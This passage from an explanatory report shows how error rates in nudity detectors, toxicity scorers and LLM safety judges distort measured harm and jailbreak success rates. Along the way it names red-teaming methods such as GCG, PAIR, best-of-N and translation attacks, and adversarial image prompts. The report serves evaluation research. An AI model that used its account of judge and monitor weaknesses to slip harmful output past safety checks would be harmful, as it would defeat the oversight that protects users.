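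The assumption of equal errors can also be false. A detector's error rates depend on the outputs it judges, so they may differ between two models that write or draw differently. Suppose safety training leaves our original model's true rate at 40 percent but changes its style, so that the detector now catches 45 percent of harmful outputs instead of 90. The flag rate falls from 39 to 21 percent, an apparent reduction of 46 percent, even though the true rate has not changed.

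Small changes in specificity have a similar effect on safe models. At a true rate of 1 percent, raising specificity from 95 to 97 percent reduces the flag rate from 5.85 to 3.87 percent. A developer might report this as a one-third reduction in harm, although the only change is that harmless outputs have become easier to classify correctly.

Even a detector that is equally accurate for both models can distort the comparison between them. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) gives an example in which two models each produce harmful answers half the time and a judge is right about 80 percent of each model's answers. Yet the expected attack success rates are 46 and 60 percent, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each model. The figures imply that it catches 76 percent of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16 percent of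 its harmless ones, compared with 90 and 30 percent for the second.

Comparisons between attacks depend on the same assumption. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks, one of which translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong. The translation attack had the highest success rate (96.0 percent) when a program counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but the lowest (2.7 percent) when an LLM judge scored the answers. In one model's results, 31 of 50 answers only translated the request back into English. The phrase search counted these as successes, so its false positive rate was especially high for this attack, high enough to rank it first.

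Evaluators need to test the assumption that a classifier's error rates are the same across models, by having people label outputs from each model and calculating sensitivity and specificity separately for each. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's performance for each model and each attack method, and note that jailbreaking studies rarely do this.

### Why a good benchmark score is not enough

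Papers often justify their choice of detector by its accuracy on a test set where about half the examples are harmful. We can't predict from that accuracy alone how the detector will behave when harm is rare. All three detectors in this table are 92.5 percent accurate on a half-harmful test set, but they give very different results for a model with a true harm rate of 1 percent.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy on a balanced test | Flag rate at a true rate of 1% | Precision at a true rate of 1% |
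|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 85.5% | 92.5% | 15.35% | 6% |
| 90% | 95% | 92.5% | 5.85% | 15% |
| 85.5% | 99.5% | 92.5% | 1.35% | 63% |

AUROC, another common score, is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful example a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. AUROC doesn't depend on how common harm is, but it summarizes performance over all thresholds, while a flag rate comes from one. If the scores of harmful and harmless outputs follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.97 could have a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 8.4 percent at one threshold, and a sensitivity of 60 percent and a false positive rate of 0.8 percent at another. If 1 percent of outputs are harmful, the detector would flag 9.2 percent of outputs at the first threshold and 1.4 percent at the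 second.

Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) report this kind of gap in *Bielik Guard*, which describes a safety classifier for Polish. On a test set made up almost entirely of harmful prompts, one version had an AUROC of 0.96 but caught only 56 percent of the harmful content at its normal threshold.

They also ran several detectors on 3,000 randomly chosen user prompts, few of which were harmful. Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B flagged about 323, and annotators judged only 44 of these harmful under the model's own policy, a precision of about 14 percent. It wrongly flagged roughly one in ten harmless prompts. On a test set where half the prompts are harmful, a detector with that false positive rate and 80 percent sensitivity would have 89 percent precision, so the weakness would be easy to overlook.

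Test sets with hardly any harmless examples are even less informative about false alarms. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) used the same collection of harmful Polish prompts to evaluate their own classifier, *Baszta*. Since 97 percent of the prompts concern crime, a program that labels everything as crime gets an F1 score (which combines precision and sensitivity) of 0.91 out of 1. When they chose *Baszta*'s thresholds using this collection, it flagged every safe text as crime.

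A reader can trust a low flag rate only if they know the detector's sensitivity and specificity at the threshold used, on outputs like those it scored. Showing that specificity is high takes many harmless examples. If a test set has 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples and the detector flags none of the harmless ones, its false positive rate could still be as high as 3 percent. If that detector then flags 2 percent of a model's outputs, every flag could be a false alarm.

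## Error rates of nudity and unsafe-image detectors

Tests of NudeNet, the detector behind most claims about erased nudity, point to different main weaknesses. In one audit, it missed almost half of the nude images and hardly ever flagged a harmless one. In a comparison with a second detector, it flagged almost six times as many images, which suggests many false alarms. Both results can be right because the tests used different images and different definitions of nudity.

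### What NudeNet and Q16 miss

Liu and colleagues tested both detectors on images from three sources, each with equal numbers of nude and harmless images. REAL has 7,600 images from the NudeNet project's own data. LAION has 2,000 images from the web collection used to train Stable Diffusion. SD-GEN has 8,000 images that Stable Diffusion generated from prompts such as "a nude woman wading through a clear, cool stream" and from matching prompts without the nudity. NudeNet flagged an image if it found any of six exposed body parts: male or female breasts, male or female genitalia, buttocks or anus.

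The paper reports accuracy, precision and sensitivity. Because half of the images are nude, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so specificity is twice the accuracy minus the sensitivity. NudeNet's specificity on SD-GEN is therefore 2 × 78.31 − 56.86 = 99.76 percent.

| Detector | Images | Precision | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | REAL | 98.96% | 49.89% | 99.47% | 0.49 |
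| NudeNet | LAION | 98.65% | 51.07% | 99.29% | 0.50 |
| NudeNet | SD-GEN | 99.58% | 56.86% | 99.76% | 0.57 |
| Q16 | REAL | 69.24% | 38.74% | 82.78% | 0.22 |
| Q16 | LAION | 87.48% | 23.30% | 96.66% | 0.20 |
| Q16 | SD-GEN | 88.38% | 5.78% | 99.24% | 0.05 |

With the SD-GEN error rates, NudeNet would understate nudity but measure a reduction fairly well. If erasure cut the true rate from 20 to 1 percent, NudeNet's flag rate would fall from 11.6 to 0.8 percent, a 93 percent reduction compared with the true 95 percent. This holds only if NudeNet makes the same errors on images generated before and after erasure. Q16's flag rate would fall from 1.8 to 0.8 percent, a reduction of only 54 percent. Q16 is therefore a poor choice for measuring nudity on its own.

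Some of NudeNet's apparent misses may be labeling errors. An image made from a "nude" prompt might show a person in water up to the shoulders, with none of the six body parts visible. To avoid such cases, Liu and colleagues selected 300 images of easily recognizable nudity from each source and checked NudeNet's results by hand. NudeNet still missed more than a quarter of the images from each source. It found at least one exposed part in 68 percent of the REAL images, 73 percent of the generated ones, and 58 percent of the LAION ones according to the paper's table, although the paper's text implies at least 68 percent for LAION.

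They also checked each image for six body parts, which makes 1,800 checks per source. NudeNet missed a part in 379 checks on REAL (21.06 percent), 446 on LAION (24.78 percent) and 215 on SD-GEN (11.94 percent), or between 0.7 and 1.5 parts per image. These percentages understate how often NudeNet misses a visible part, because the checks include parts that weren't in the picture. If the average image showed three of the six parts, NudeNet missed 42, 50 and 24 percent of them, in the same order. It detected a part that wasn't there only 2, 2 and 13 times. These errors affect the results of papers that count detected parts instead of flagged images.

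A third method in the audit was almost as accurate as NudeNet on the generated images but made the opposite errors. It used CLIP to decide whether an image was closer to "nude" or to "properly dressed". It caught 99.4 percent of the nude images, but its specificity works out to only 56.4 percent. If 1 percent of a model's images contained nudity, NudeNet would flag 0.8 percent of its images and the CLIP method would flag 44 percent.

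Liu and colleagues trained a replacement, MultClf, on other images from the same three sources. Its sensitivity and specificity on SD-GEN were both about 99 percent. These figures are probably a best case, since the training and test images came from the same kinds of prompts. On REAL, its specificity was about 87 percent, much lower than NudeNet's.

### NudeNet and LlavaGuard on the same images

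In *TEA*, Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe an erasure method that retrains only the text encoder. To test it on FLUX.1-dev, they generated images from Ring-A-Bell's adversarial prompts and two similar sets, MMA and P4D. They scored the images with NudeNet, using a threshold of 0.45 for MMA and 0.6 for the other sets. They also scored them with LlavaGuard, a vision-language model fine-tuned to rate images as safe or unsafe and assign each image to one of nine categories. They counted an image only if LlavaGuard rated it unsafe for nudity or sexual content.

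| Prompts | Original model, NudeNet | Original model, LlavaGuard | After TEA, NudeNet | After TEA, LlavaGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | 67.90% | 11.50% | 12.20% | 0.30% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 72.15% | 46.84% | 48.10% | 16.46% |
| P4D | 58.68% | 20.66% | 13.22% | 0.83% |

The choice of detector affects the measured improvement as well as the baseline. On Ring-A-Bell, TEA reduces successful attacks by a third when measured with NudeNet and by two thirds when measured with LlavaGuard.

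The two detectors can't both be accurate on the original model's MMA images. If NudeNet were as specific as in the SD-GEN test, nearly all of its flags would be correct, so at least two thirds of the images would contain nudity and LlavaGuard would have flagged at most 17 percent of those. If LlavaGuard's 11.5 percent were the true rate, NudeNet would have flagged at least 64 percent of the harmless images, more than 250 times the false positive rate calculated from Liu and colleagues' figures.

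Farashah and colleagues suspect that NudeNet is producing false positives. They show examples of the edited model's images that it flagged, in which people are clothed but have bare shoulders, midriffs or upper chests. They suggest that FLUX's higher resolution and more realistic skin may trigger a body-part detector more easily. This is plausible, but they don't report human labels for the images, so we don't know how many nude images LlavaGuard missed.

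The detectors also apply different standards. NudeNet detects body parts, while LlavaGuard classifies images by whether they violate a safety policy. One of the adversarial prompts in the paper is for an image of a shirtless politician. An image that followed this prompt would count as nudity under any NudeNet list that includes male breasts, but few safety policies would forbid it. This difference in standards therefore explains part of the gap, and people would have to label the images under both standards to find out how much.

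The share of images NudeNet flags for these prompts also varies between papers. Lee and colleagues also ran FLUX.1-dev on MMA with a NudeNet threshold of 0.45, and NudeNet flagged 25.40 percent of the images, compared with 67.90 percent in *TEA*. There is a similar gap for Stable Diffusion 1.4, where Lee and colleagues report 67.90 percent and *TEA* reports 93.20 percent. Lee and colleagues counted six body parts. If Farashah and colleagues also counted bellies and armpits, as several papers do, that could explain many of the extra flags. Different NudeNet versions or image settings could also contribute.

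Other detectors' results differ just as much. *From Seed to Harvest* (2025) tested methods of writing prompts that make image models produce unsafe pictures. For one set of prompts, the average success rate was 51.36 percent according to NudeNet, 12.48 percent according to Q16 and 1.52 percent according to Stable Diffusion's safety filter. NudeNet and the safety filter both specialize in sexual content, so a difference in subject matter can't explain why NudeNet's rate is 34 times the filter's.

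### How a detector can miss too much and flag too much

Nude art is the clearest example of how the standard determines whether a result counts as a miss or a false alarm. In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) tested three classifiers that label a whole image safe or unsafe. One came from the NudeNet project but is not the body-part detector that erasure papers use. The test images were 143 artworks that social media platforms had censored, 3,173 nudes from the online art collection WikiArt and 3,043 pornographic images from Reddit.

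| Classifier | Censored art flagged | WikiArt nudes flagged | Pornography flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet's classifier | 34.7% | 8.0% | 95.8% |
| OpenNSFW2 (Yahoo's model) | 47.9% | 35.8% | 94.7% |
| Private Detector (from the dating app Bumble) | 21.5% | 7.4% | 72.2% |

Riccio and colleagues treat all artistic nudity as safe, so they count every flag in the first two columns as a false alarm. By that standard, NudeNet's classifier wrongly flags 8 percent of the WikiArt nudes. If the classifier were meant to flag all nudity, the same result would mean it misses 92 percent of them. A platform that wants to block pornography but allow art uses the first standard, while an erasure paper that claims to remove nudity uses the second.

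The threshold also shifts the balance between false alarms and misses. Private Detector raises the fewest false alarms on art but misses more than a quarter of the pornography. Riccio and colleagues conclude that it is more permissive toward nudity in general rather than better at telling art from pornography. In the *TEA* comparison, NudeNet used a lower threshold for MMA (0.45 instead of 0.6), which also made flags more likely.

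A detector's measured specificity also depends on the harmless images in the test, because some are much easier to classify than others. The harmless prompts in SD-GEN left out the nudity, so many of the resulting images probably showed fully dressed people. Adversarial prompts push a model toward nudity, so many of their harmless results may be close to nudity, such as people in swimwear. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.24 percent of ordinary clothed people but half of all people in revealing clothes. Its specificity is 99.8 percent if all the harmless images show ordinary clothed people, but about 83 percent if a third of them show revealing clothes, even though the detector and threshold are the same.

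Differences between the two studies can explain both sets of findings. Liu and colleagues tested NudeNet on Stable Diffusion's images, counted only six body parts and used easy harmless examples, so few false alarms were possible. Farashah and colleagues used a newer, more realistic generator and prompts designed to produce borderline images. A reader therefore can't assume that NudeNet's 57 percent sensitivity and 99.8 percent specificity hold in a FLUX experiment. Without labels for some of that experiment's images, we can't tell whether the published flag rate is too high or too low.

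### Violence, hate and self-harm

In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested detectors for 11 kinds of unsafe content. They used 158 keywords to search the LAION-5B collection for real-world images and Lexica for AI-generated ones. They labeled the results themselves and agreed only moderately with one another. After removing unclear images, they had 6,098 safe and 4,048 unsafe ones.

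The table shows F1 scores on AI-generated images for four of the categories, with scores on real-world images in parentheses. A dash means that the detector doesn't cover the category or that the paper gives no score for it. MultiHeaded is a CLIP-based classifier trained on AI-generated images, and the last three rows are vision-language models.

| Detector | Violence | Hate | Self-harm | Sexual |
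|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 0.61 (0.69) | 0.34 (0.64) | 0.52 (0.42) | – |
| MultiHeaded | 0.53 (0.25) | 0.23 (0.32) | – (0.00) | 0.82 (0.69) |
| Stable Diffusion's filter | – | – | – | 0.73 (0.83) |
| NSFW_Detector | – | – | – | 0.68 (0.78) |
| NudeNet | – | – | – | 0.60 (0.65) |
| LLaVA | 0.63 (0.41) | 0.17 (0.23) | 0.66 (0.45) | 0.87 (0.67) |
| InstructBLIP | 0.63 (0.61) | 0.18 (0.35) | 0.38 (0.28) | 0.76 (0.80) |
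| GPT-4V | 0.71 (0.77) | 0.25 (0.56) | 0.61 (0.56) | 0.83 (0.87) |

Hate is the hardest category. Across both kinds of images, Q16 missed 30.6 percent of the hateful ones and wrongly flagged 16.6 percent of the others. GPT-4V missed only 14.4 percent but wrongly flagged 42.5 percent. If that rate held elsewhere, GPT-4V could flag more than 40 percent of a model's images even if none were hateful. The harmless images came from searches for hateful content, so they were probably harder to classify than average. Both detectors missed 58 of the same hateful images, including some that showed well-known symbols such as a tattooed swastika.

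Many erasure papers combine Q16 and NudeNet and count an image as unsafe if either detector flags it, as Konovalova and colleagues did in their seven-category test. Qu and colleagues calculated an F1 score of 0.665 for this combination across the categories it covers. A drop in the combined flag rate could mean less violence, less nudity or fewer false alarms, so papers need to publish results for each category.

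The F1 scores for real and generated images aren't directly comparable, because F1 also falls when harmful images are rarer. But Qu and colleagues found a likely cause for some of the lower scores. Many of the misclassified AI images were artistic or were grids of several small pictures. To test this, they took 17 realistic sexual or violent images that the detectors had classified correctly and made six oil-painting versions of each, with increasing strength, and three grid versions. They checked by hand that the painted versions still showed the same content. NudeNet, NSFW_Detector and Q16 generally made more mistakes as the painting style grew stronger or the grid finer.

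In this small experiment, as on WikiArt, detectors that work well on photographs react less to painted bodies. An erasure method that turns photographs into paintings could therefore reduce the flag rate without removing any nudity. Riccio and colleagues would welcome the weaker reaction to paintings because they want art to pass, while Qu and colleagues count it as a failure because they judge an image by its content regardless of style.

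In Liu and colleagues' audit, though, NudeNet's sensitivity was slightly higher on generated images than on real ones. The audit's prompts described simple scenes, while Lexica's users often wanted elaborate artwork. Qu and colleagues also tested a different NudeNet model. A detector's score on "AI-generated images" depends on which generator and prompts produced them.

### Differences by sex, skin tone and age

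Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, examined three common NSFW classifiers and found that they wrongly flagged women more often than men, even in pictures of everyday activities. The classifiers also made more mistakes on images of younger people and people with lighter skin. Fewer false alarms for darker skin aren't necessarily an advantage, because if a detector reacts less strongly to darker skin, it will also miss more nudity in images of darker-skinned people.

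Two of the three classifiers in the art study showed a similar difference by sex. NudeNet's classifier flagged 8.3 percent of WikiArt's female nudes and 5.5 percent of the male ones, and Private Detector flagged 7.7 and 4.5 percent. OpenNSFW2 flagged about 35 percent of both. All three classifiers flagged 81 of the WikiArt images as unsafe, and 75 of these (93 percent) showed at least one woman. The collection has four times as many female nudes as male ones, so we would expect about 80 percent even without any bias.

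Whether OpenNSFW2 flagged an artwork depended more on the work's period than on the sex of its subject. It flagged 51 percent of the female nudes painted before 1800 but 21 percent of those made since 2000. NudeNet's classifier flagged 10.3 percent of the older group and 7.9 percent of the newer one.

These differences can distort a comparison between two models if the models generate different people. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 8 percent of clothed women and 4 percent of clothed men. If a model that generated only women starts generating equal numbers of women and men, the false positive rate falls from 8 to 6 percent. If the model produces almost no nudity, this would look like a 25 percent reduction in nudity. To rule this out, evaluators need to measure the detector's errors separately for women and men, and check whether the mix of people has changed.

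### What a vision-language judge improves and what it costs

A single vision-language model can check for every category of unsafe image, and its prompt partly shows the standard it applies. For example, *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) asked LLaVA whether an image showed nudity or sexual content, defined as bare breasts, exposed genitalia or a sexual act. Under this definition, bare buttocks alone don't count.

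GPT-4V had the highest overall F1 score in the UnsafeBench test, 0.709, but its advantage varied by category. For AI-generated sexual images, LLaVA scored 0.87, GPT-4V 0.83 and the much smaller MultiHeaded 0.82, so training a small classifier on generated images may be almost as effective as using a large general model, at least for nudity. Qu and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaVA on their labeled images to create PerspectiveVision, an open-source detector that had the best results across five other datasets.

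The wording of the prompt has a large effect. GPT-4V's F1 score was 0.61 when Qu and colleagues asked it to classify an image as safe or unsafe, and 0.68 or 0.71 when they included definitions. They therefore asked each question in three ways and took the majority answer. GPT-4V cost about $20 and took 50 minutes per 1,000 images. At that rate, classifying one image for each of the 4,703 I2P prompts would cost about $94 and take almost four hours, and asking in three ways would triple both figures. Newer models may be cheaper than these 2024 figures, but evaluators who test ten erasure methods still have to pay to classify ten sets of images.

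Newer vision-language models also miss nudity. In *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards*, classifiers such as GPT-4o and Gemini misclassified 4.1 to 36 percent of synthetic nude and sexual images.

Refusals by the judge model can also inflate the measured rate of nudity. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* counted each image that GPT-4o declined to score as unsafe with a probability of 1, and Qu and colleagues also treated refusals as unsafe. This makes sense if the model refuses only when it sees the content being measured, but it might also refuse because of violence or a recognizable person, and the image would then be wrongly counted as nudity. If a judge flags 3 of 100 images for nudity and refuses to score another 5, the reported rate is 8 percent, although the judge identified nudity in only 3 percent. Evaluators can avoid this ambiguity by reporting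 refusals separately and having a person label those images.

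## Error rates of toxicity scorers and LLM safety judges

Perspective API, long the standard toxicity scorer, reacts strongly to swear words and often misses abuse in polite language. LLM judges are better at following meaning, and their developers report that they agree with people more than 90 percent of the time. But a large test with human labels found judges hardly better than guessing on answers that are neither clear refusals nor clear help, which many jailbreaks produce.

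### Swear words, identity terms and polite abuse

Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, wrote 250 short sentences to expose Perspective's weaknesses. Perspective scored "We don't admit people from your race in this forum" at 0.36 and "It's so freaking crazy that he surfed a 40-foot wave" at 0.67. At the usual threshold of 0.5, only the remark about surfing counts as toxic.

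Perspective flagged all 18 of the harmless sentences that contained swear words. It flagged 34 sentences in total, of which about 9 were among the 181 classed as toxic based on human ratings, for a sensitivity of 5 percent and a precision of 26 percent.

These rates don't describe ordinary text, because Piedras and colleagues tested most of their abusive sentences on Perspective and kept those that scored below 0.5. They also supplied the human ratings themselves. But Perspective probably caught no more than 9 of the 80 abusive sentences they wrote without testing them first. GPT-3, a general language model from 2020, caught 52 percent of the toxic sentences when the prompt included a few examples. It also flagged 83 percent of the harmless sentences with swear words, so this mistake isn't specific to Perspective.

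Mentioning a group of people can also raise the score. Hartmann and colleagues review a decade of studies, beginning with Jigsaw's own 2018 finding that sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Later studies found that Perspective too often flagged African-American English, LGBTQ content and reclaimed slurs (insults that the targeted group has adopted for itself). It also missed much of the hate speech that readers need background knowledge to recognize. *Toxic Bias* (2023) cites earlier research in which replacing open antisemitism with well-known coded terms substantially lowered the score.

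Errors also differ between languages. *Toxic Bias* mainly finds that Perspective scores German text as more toxic than text in other languages. Hartmann and colleagues report the opposite error in Hindi, with an abusive word scoring 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97. If a model answers in several languages, its measured toxicity rate therefore depends partly on the share of answers in each.

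A model's flag rate also depends on which topics it mentions. If a model stops mentioning gay people, for example, its flag rate can fall even though it is no more polite than before.

Perspective does even worse when researchers use it to measure something other than toxicity. One study compared its scores with human judgments of incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. Hartmann and colleagues report that the F1 score was only 0.33 at the best possible threshold.

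### How silent updates changed published results

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, usually without telling its users, so some of the errors above may have shrunk since researchers measured them. Retraining also meant that the same text could score differently from year to year, which made published comparisons unreliable.

In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023) measured how Perspective's scores had changed by rescoring the prompts in *RealToxicityPrompts*, which Perspective had scored before September 2020. Under the earlier scores, 21,744 prompts counted as toxic. In February 2023, only 11,676 did, a fall of 46 percent (the paper's text says 49 percent, which doesn't match these counts). About 10,000 prompts had changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 had changed in the other direction.

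Many of the prompts rescored as harmless contained words such as "black", "white" and "sex". This suggests that Jigsaw had corrected some false alarms about identity terms, so the newer scores may well be more accurate. The problem is that researchers were comparing newer scores with older ones.

The maintainers of HELM, a Stanford benchmark, scored each language model's outputs for toxicity when they added the model, so models added at different times could receive scores from different versions of Perspective. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the saved outputs of all 37 models in April 2023. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. At least 11 models therefore changed rank although their own share of toxic outputs hadn't changed.

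OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved the most, rising from 35th place to 23rd, where first place is the least toxic. Its share of toxic outputs fell from 10.7 to 9.0 percent. That drop of 1.7 percentage points moved it twelve places because many models had similar scores, so a small error in the detector could reorder much of the table. The least toxic models hardly changed rank.

Studies of methods for reducing toxicity had the same weakness, because researchers often copied older methods' scores from earlier papers and scored only their own outputs. UDDIA, a method published in 2022, had an average worst-case toxicity of 33.2 percent. This measure takes the highest score among 25 continuations of each prompt and averages it over all prompts. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same texts a few months later, the figure was 23.6 percent. An unannounced update to the scorer had lowered it by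 29 percent, a reduction that would be a respectable result for a new method.

Evaluators who scored all their outputs with the newer version of the scorer could still get misleading results if they kept the old prompt labels. Thousands of the prompts labeled "toxic" in 2020 score as harmless under the newer version, and models tend to continue milder prompts with milder text. Pozzobon and colleagues found that combining old prompt labels with new continuation scores made models look less toxic after "toxic" prompts than they did when both had new scores.

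Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmark maintainers keep a fixed set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. If the scores have changed, the maintainers should rescore every older model. Researchers can help by publishing their models' outputs and the date they were scored.

### What happens to benchmarks after Perspective closes

Rescoring will no longer be possible after 31 December 2026, when Perspective shuts down. Jigsaw isn't offering direct support to users switching to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that had used or studied Perspective, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to remove toxic text from training data.

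To preserve part of the record, researchers used Perspective to score 77 public datasets, including *RealToxicityPrompts*, between May and August 2026 and released the scores for 5.9 million texts. Perspective doesn't reveal its version number, so they recorded the time of each request. The release contains scores and identifiers but not the texts, which users have to get from the original datasets.

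Researchers can use the archive to study Perspective's errors or compare a new detector's scores with Perspective's on the same texts, but it has no scores for text from new models. They can still use the prompts in *RealToxicityPrompts*, but they will need another detector to score the continuations, and the resulting rate won't be comparable with GPT-2's published one. For a fair comparison, they would also have to run the new detector on GPT-2's saved outputs.

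None of the existing replacements solves every problem. Detoxify, a popular open-source scorer, was trained on Jigsaw's comment data and, according to its documentation, treats profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. OpenAI's free moderation service uses the same name for whichever model is latest, so OpenAI can replace the model without users noticing, as Jigsaw did. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma have downloadable weights, so researchers can keep using the same version. But users give these models a written policy, so two papers can use the same weights and still apply different definitions of harm.

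Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open-weight classifiers. Many evaluators already use LLM judges, whose errors are harder to summarize than Perspective's.

### Four judges on outputs that another judge had flagged

Developers of LLM judges usually report good results on their own test sets. HarmBench reports that its classifier agreed with human labels on about 93 percent of roughly 600 validation outputs. Meta reported that Llama Guard achieved an area under the precision-recall curve of about 0.95 on responses in its own test set. This measure summarizes precision across all levels of sensitivity, and a perfect detector scores 1.

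*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much less favorable results. It tested five methods of getting four open-weight models to comply with 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. The simplest method was to ask directly, several times if necessary. GCG added a string of characters optimized to make the model start its response by agreeing, and a variant optimized the string for a judge's score instead. PAIR used a second language model to rewrite the request, and best-of-N tried many randomly altered versions of it.

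People rated outputs from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and 3 or more counted as harmful. They judged whether the model complied, so an answer could count as harmful even if its instructions wouldn't work. The researchers rated 2,370 outputs themselves and paid outside workers to rate another 4,272. When the researchers checked 90 of the workers' ratings, they agreed on whether the output was harmful in 95 percent of cases.

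The two groups of ratings add up to 6,642, which is also the total in the abstract of the version of *A Coin Flip for Safety* accepted at the ICML conference. The 6,442 that appears once in the March 2026 text is therefore probably a misprint. The March text also gives the 1,437 outputs it describes as harmful as 78 percent of the total, but they are 22 percent. The counts are more likely to be right than the percentages, because the paper reports fewer outputs at each higher rating, which means the top three ratings can't make up more than 60 percent of the total.

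The main test used 2,746 outputs, selected so that half were harmful for each combination of model and attack. Random guessing would therefore be right 50 percent of the time. The researchers tested HarmBench's classifier, Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge, which are all fine-tuned for safety judgments. The paper gives their average accuracy as 57 percent in one place and 53 percent in another.

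Accuracy depended on which model wrote the answers. When the researchers asked for harmful content directly, HarmBench's classifier correctly classified 45 percent of the answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 58 percent of those from the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma.

Changing JailJudge's threshold wouldn't have solved the problem, because its scores didn't separate harmful answers from harmless ones well. On answers from Llama-3.1-8B, its AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack. At 0.48, it was slightly more likely to give the higher score to a harmless answer than to a harmful one.

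### Correcting the attack success rate

False alarms can make an attack look much more successful than it was. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects for this by multiplying each attack's success rate by the judge's precision. On Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, the best-of-N attack had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. The paper shows these rates only in charts, but a hypothetical case shows how large the effect can be. If a judge counts 90 percent of attacks as successful and only 22 percent of its flags are correct, the corrected rate is about 20 percent.

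Multiplying a flag rate by precision removes false alarms but doesn't add back the harmful outputs that the judge missed. The result is the share of outputs that are both harmful and flagged, which equals the true rate times the judge's sensitivity. If the judge catches half of all harmful outputs, the true rate is twice the corrected one. Precision also has to be measured on the same model and attack as the flag rate. False alarms accumulate when an attack makes many attempts at each request, which is covered in the later section on optimization against detectors.

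We can't determine from the study how many harmful outputs the judges missed overall, because people rated only the outputs that another judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged. Most jailbreak attempts fail, so the researchers ran StrongREJECT on all the outputs first to spare people from reading a vast number of plain refusals. As a result, the human raters never saw the harmful outputs that StrongREJECT missed or the harmless ones it classified correctly.

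The test includes only outputs that StrongREJECT flagged as harmful, which makes it much harder than an ordinary test. StrongREJECT had already misclassified every harmless output in it, and other judges are likely to make mistakes on the same outputs. The accuracies of 53 to 57 percent therefore apply to these flagged outputs, not to everything a model writes under attack.

Still, the selected outputs matter most for an attack success rate, because nearly all flags come from outputs that look at least somewhat harmful. The human standard was also quite broad, counting both partial answers full of warnings and instructions that wouldn't work as harmful. Only 22 percent of StrongREJECT's flags were correct by this standard, and a stricter one that required useful instructions would have made its precision even lower.

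### How a judge can be right 91 percent of the time and still double the rate

Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs in a jailbreak test. The judge correctly labels 8,000 of them, all clear refusals. The other 2,000 are difficult cases, of which 440 (22 percent) are harmful. Among the difficult cases, the judge flags 55 percent of the harmful outputs and 45 percent of the harmless ones.

| | Outputs | Flagged | Labeled correctly |
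|---|---|---|---|
| Clear refusals | 8,000 | 0 | 8,000 |
| Difficult and harmless | 1,560 | 702 | 858 |
| Difficult and harmful | 440 | 242 | 242 |
| **Total** | **10,000** | **944** | **9,100** |

The judge is right 91 percent of the time, close to what developers report. But its flag rate is 9.4 percent when the true rate is 4.4 percent, and three quarters of its flags are false alarms. A judge can therefore have high agreement on a broad test set and still perform near-randomly on difficult outputs. We can learn little about the flag rate from accuracy when most of a judge's correct answers are on clear refusals.

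This example assumes the easy outputs are all refusals, but a developer's test set might also include many obviously harmful answers, which would raise accuracy in the same way. The newer study also used different models and attacks from those the judges were developed on, so some of the drop may come from distribution shift as well as the selection of difficult cases.

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) checked 240 outputs, deliberately including many on which automated judges disagreed. Two of the paper's authors labeled the outputs and settled their differences. They found 132 to be clearly safe or clearly harmful, and the other 108 ambiguous or only partly compliant. On the 132 clear outputs, GPT-4o matched the human label 103 times (78%) and Llama Guard 102 times (77%).

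At the error rates given earlier, the judges in the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark would classify about 73 percent of responses correctly if half were harmful.

| Test | How the outputs were chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | Developers' own validation set | 93% |
| GPT-4o in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* | Clear cases, from a sample with many judge disagreements | 78% |
| Llama Guard in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* | The same 132 outputs | 77% |
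| MLCommons judges | Responses to jailbreaks, adjusted to half harmful | 73% |
| Four judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* | Already flagged by another judge, half harmful | 53–57% |

The tests used different judges and definitions of harm, so we can't attribute all of the decline to difficulty. But to interpret a judge's reported accuracy, a reader needs to know how the developers chose the test outputs and whether those outputs resemble the ones the judge is now scoring.

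### Violence is easier to judge than financial advice

Some kinds of harmful content are harder to recognize than others. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six general-purpose language models judge the same answers. Of these, 300 concerned professional advice and automated decisions, such as estimating a credit score or deciding whom to hire, and 56 responded to requests about violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the answers and was also one of the judges.

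The judges agreed on whether an answer was safe in about 92 percent of comparisons for the violence group and 74 percent for the advice group. The advice group's figure is no better than chance, because two judges who each randomly label 85 percent of answers safe will agree about 74 percent of the time.

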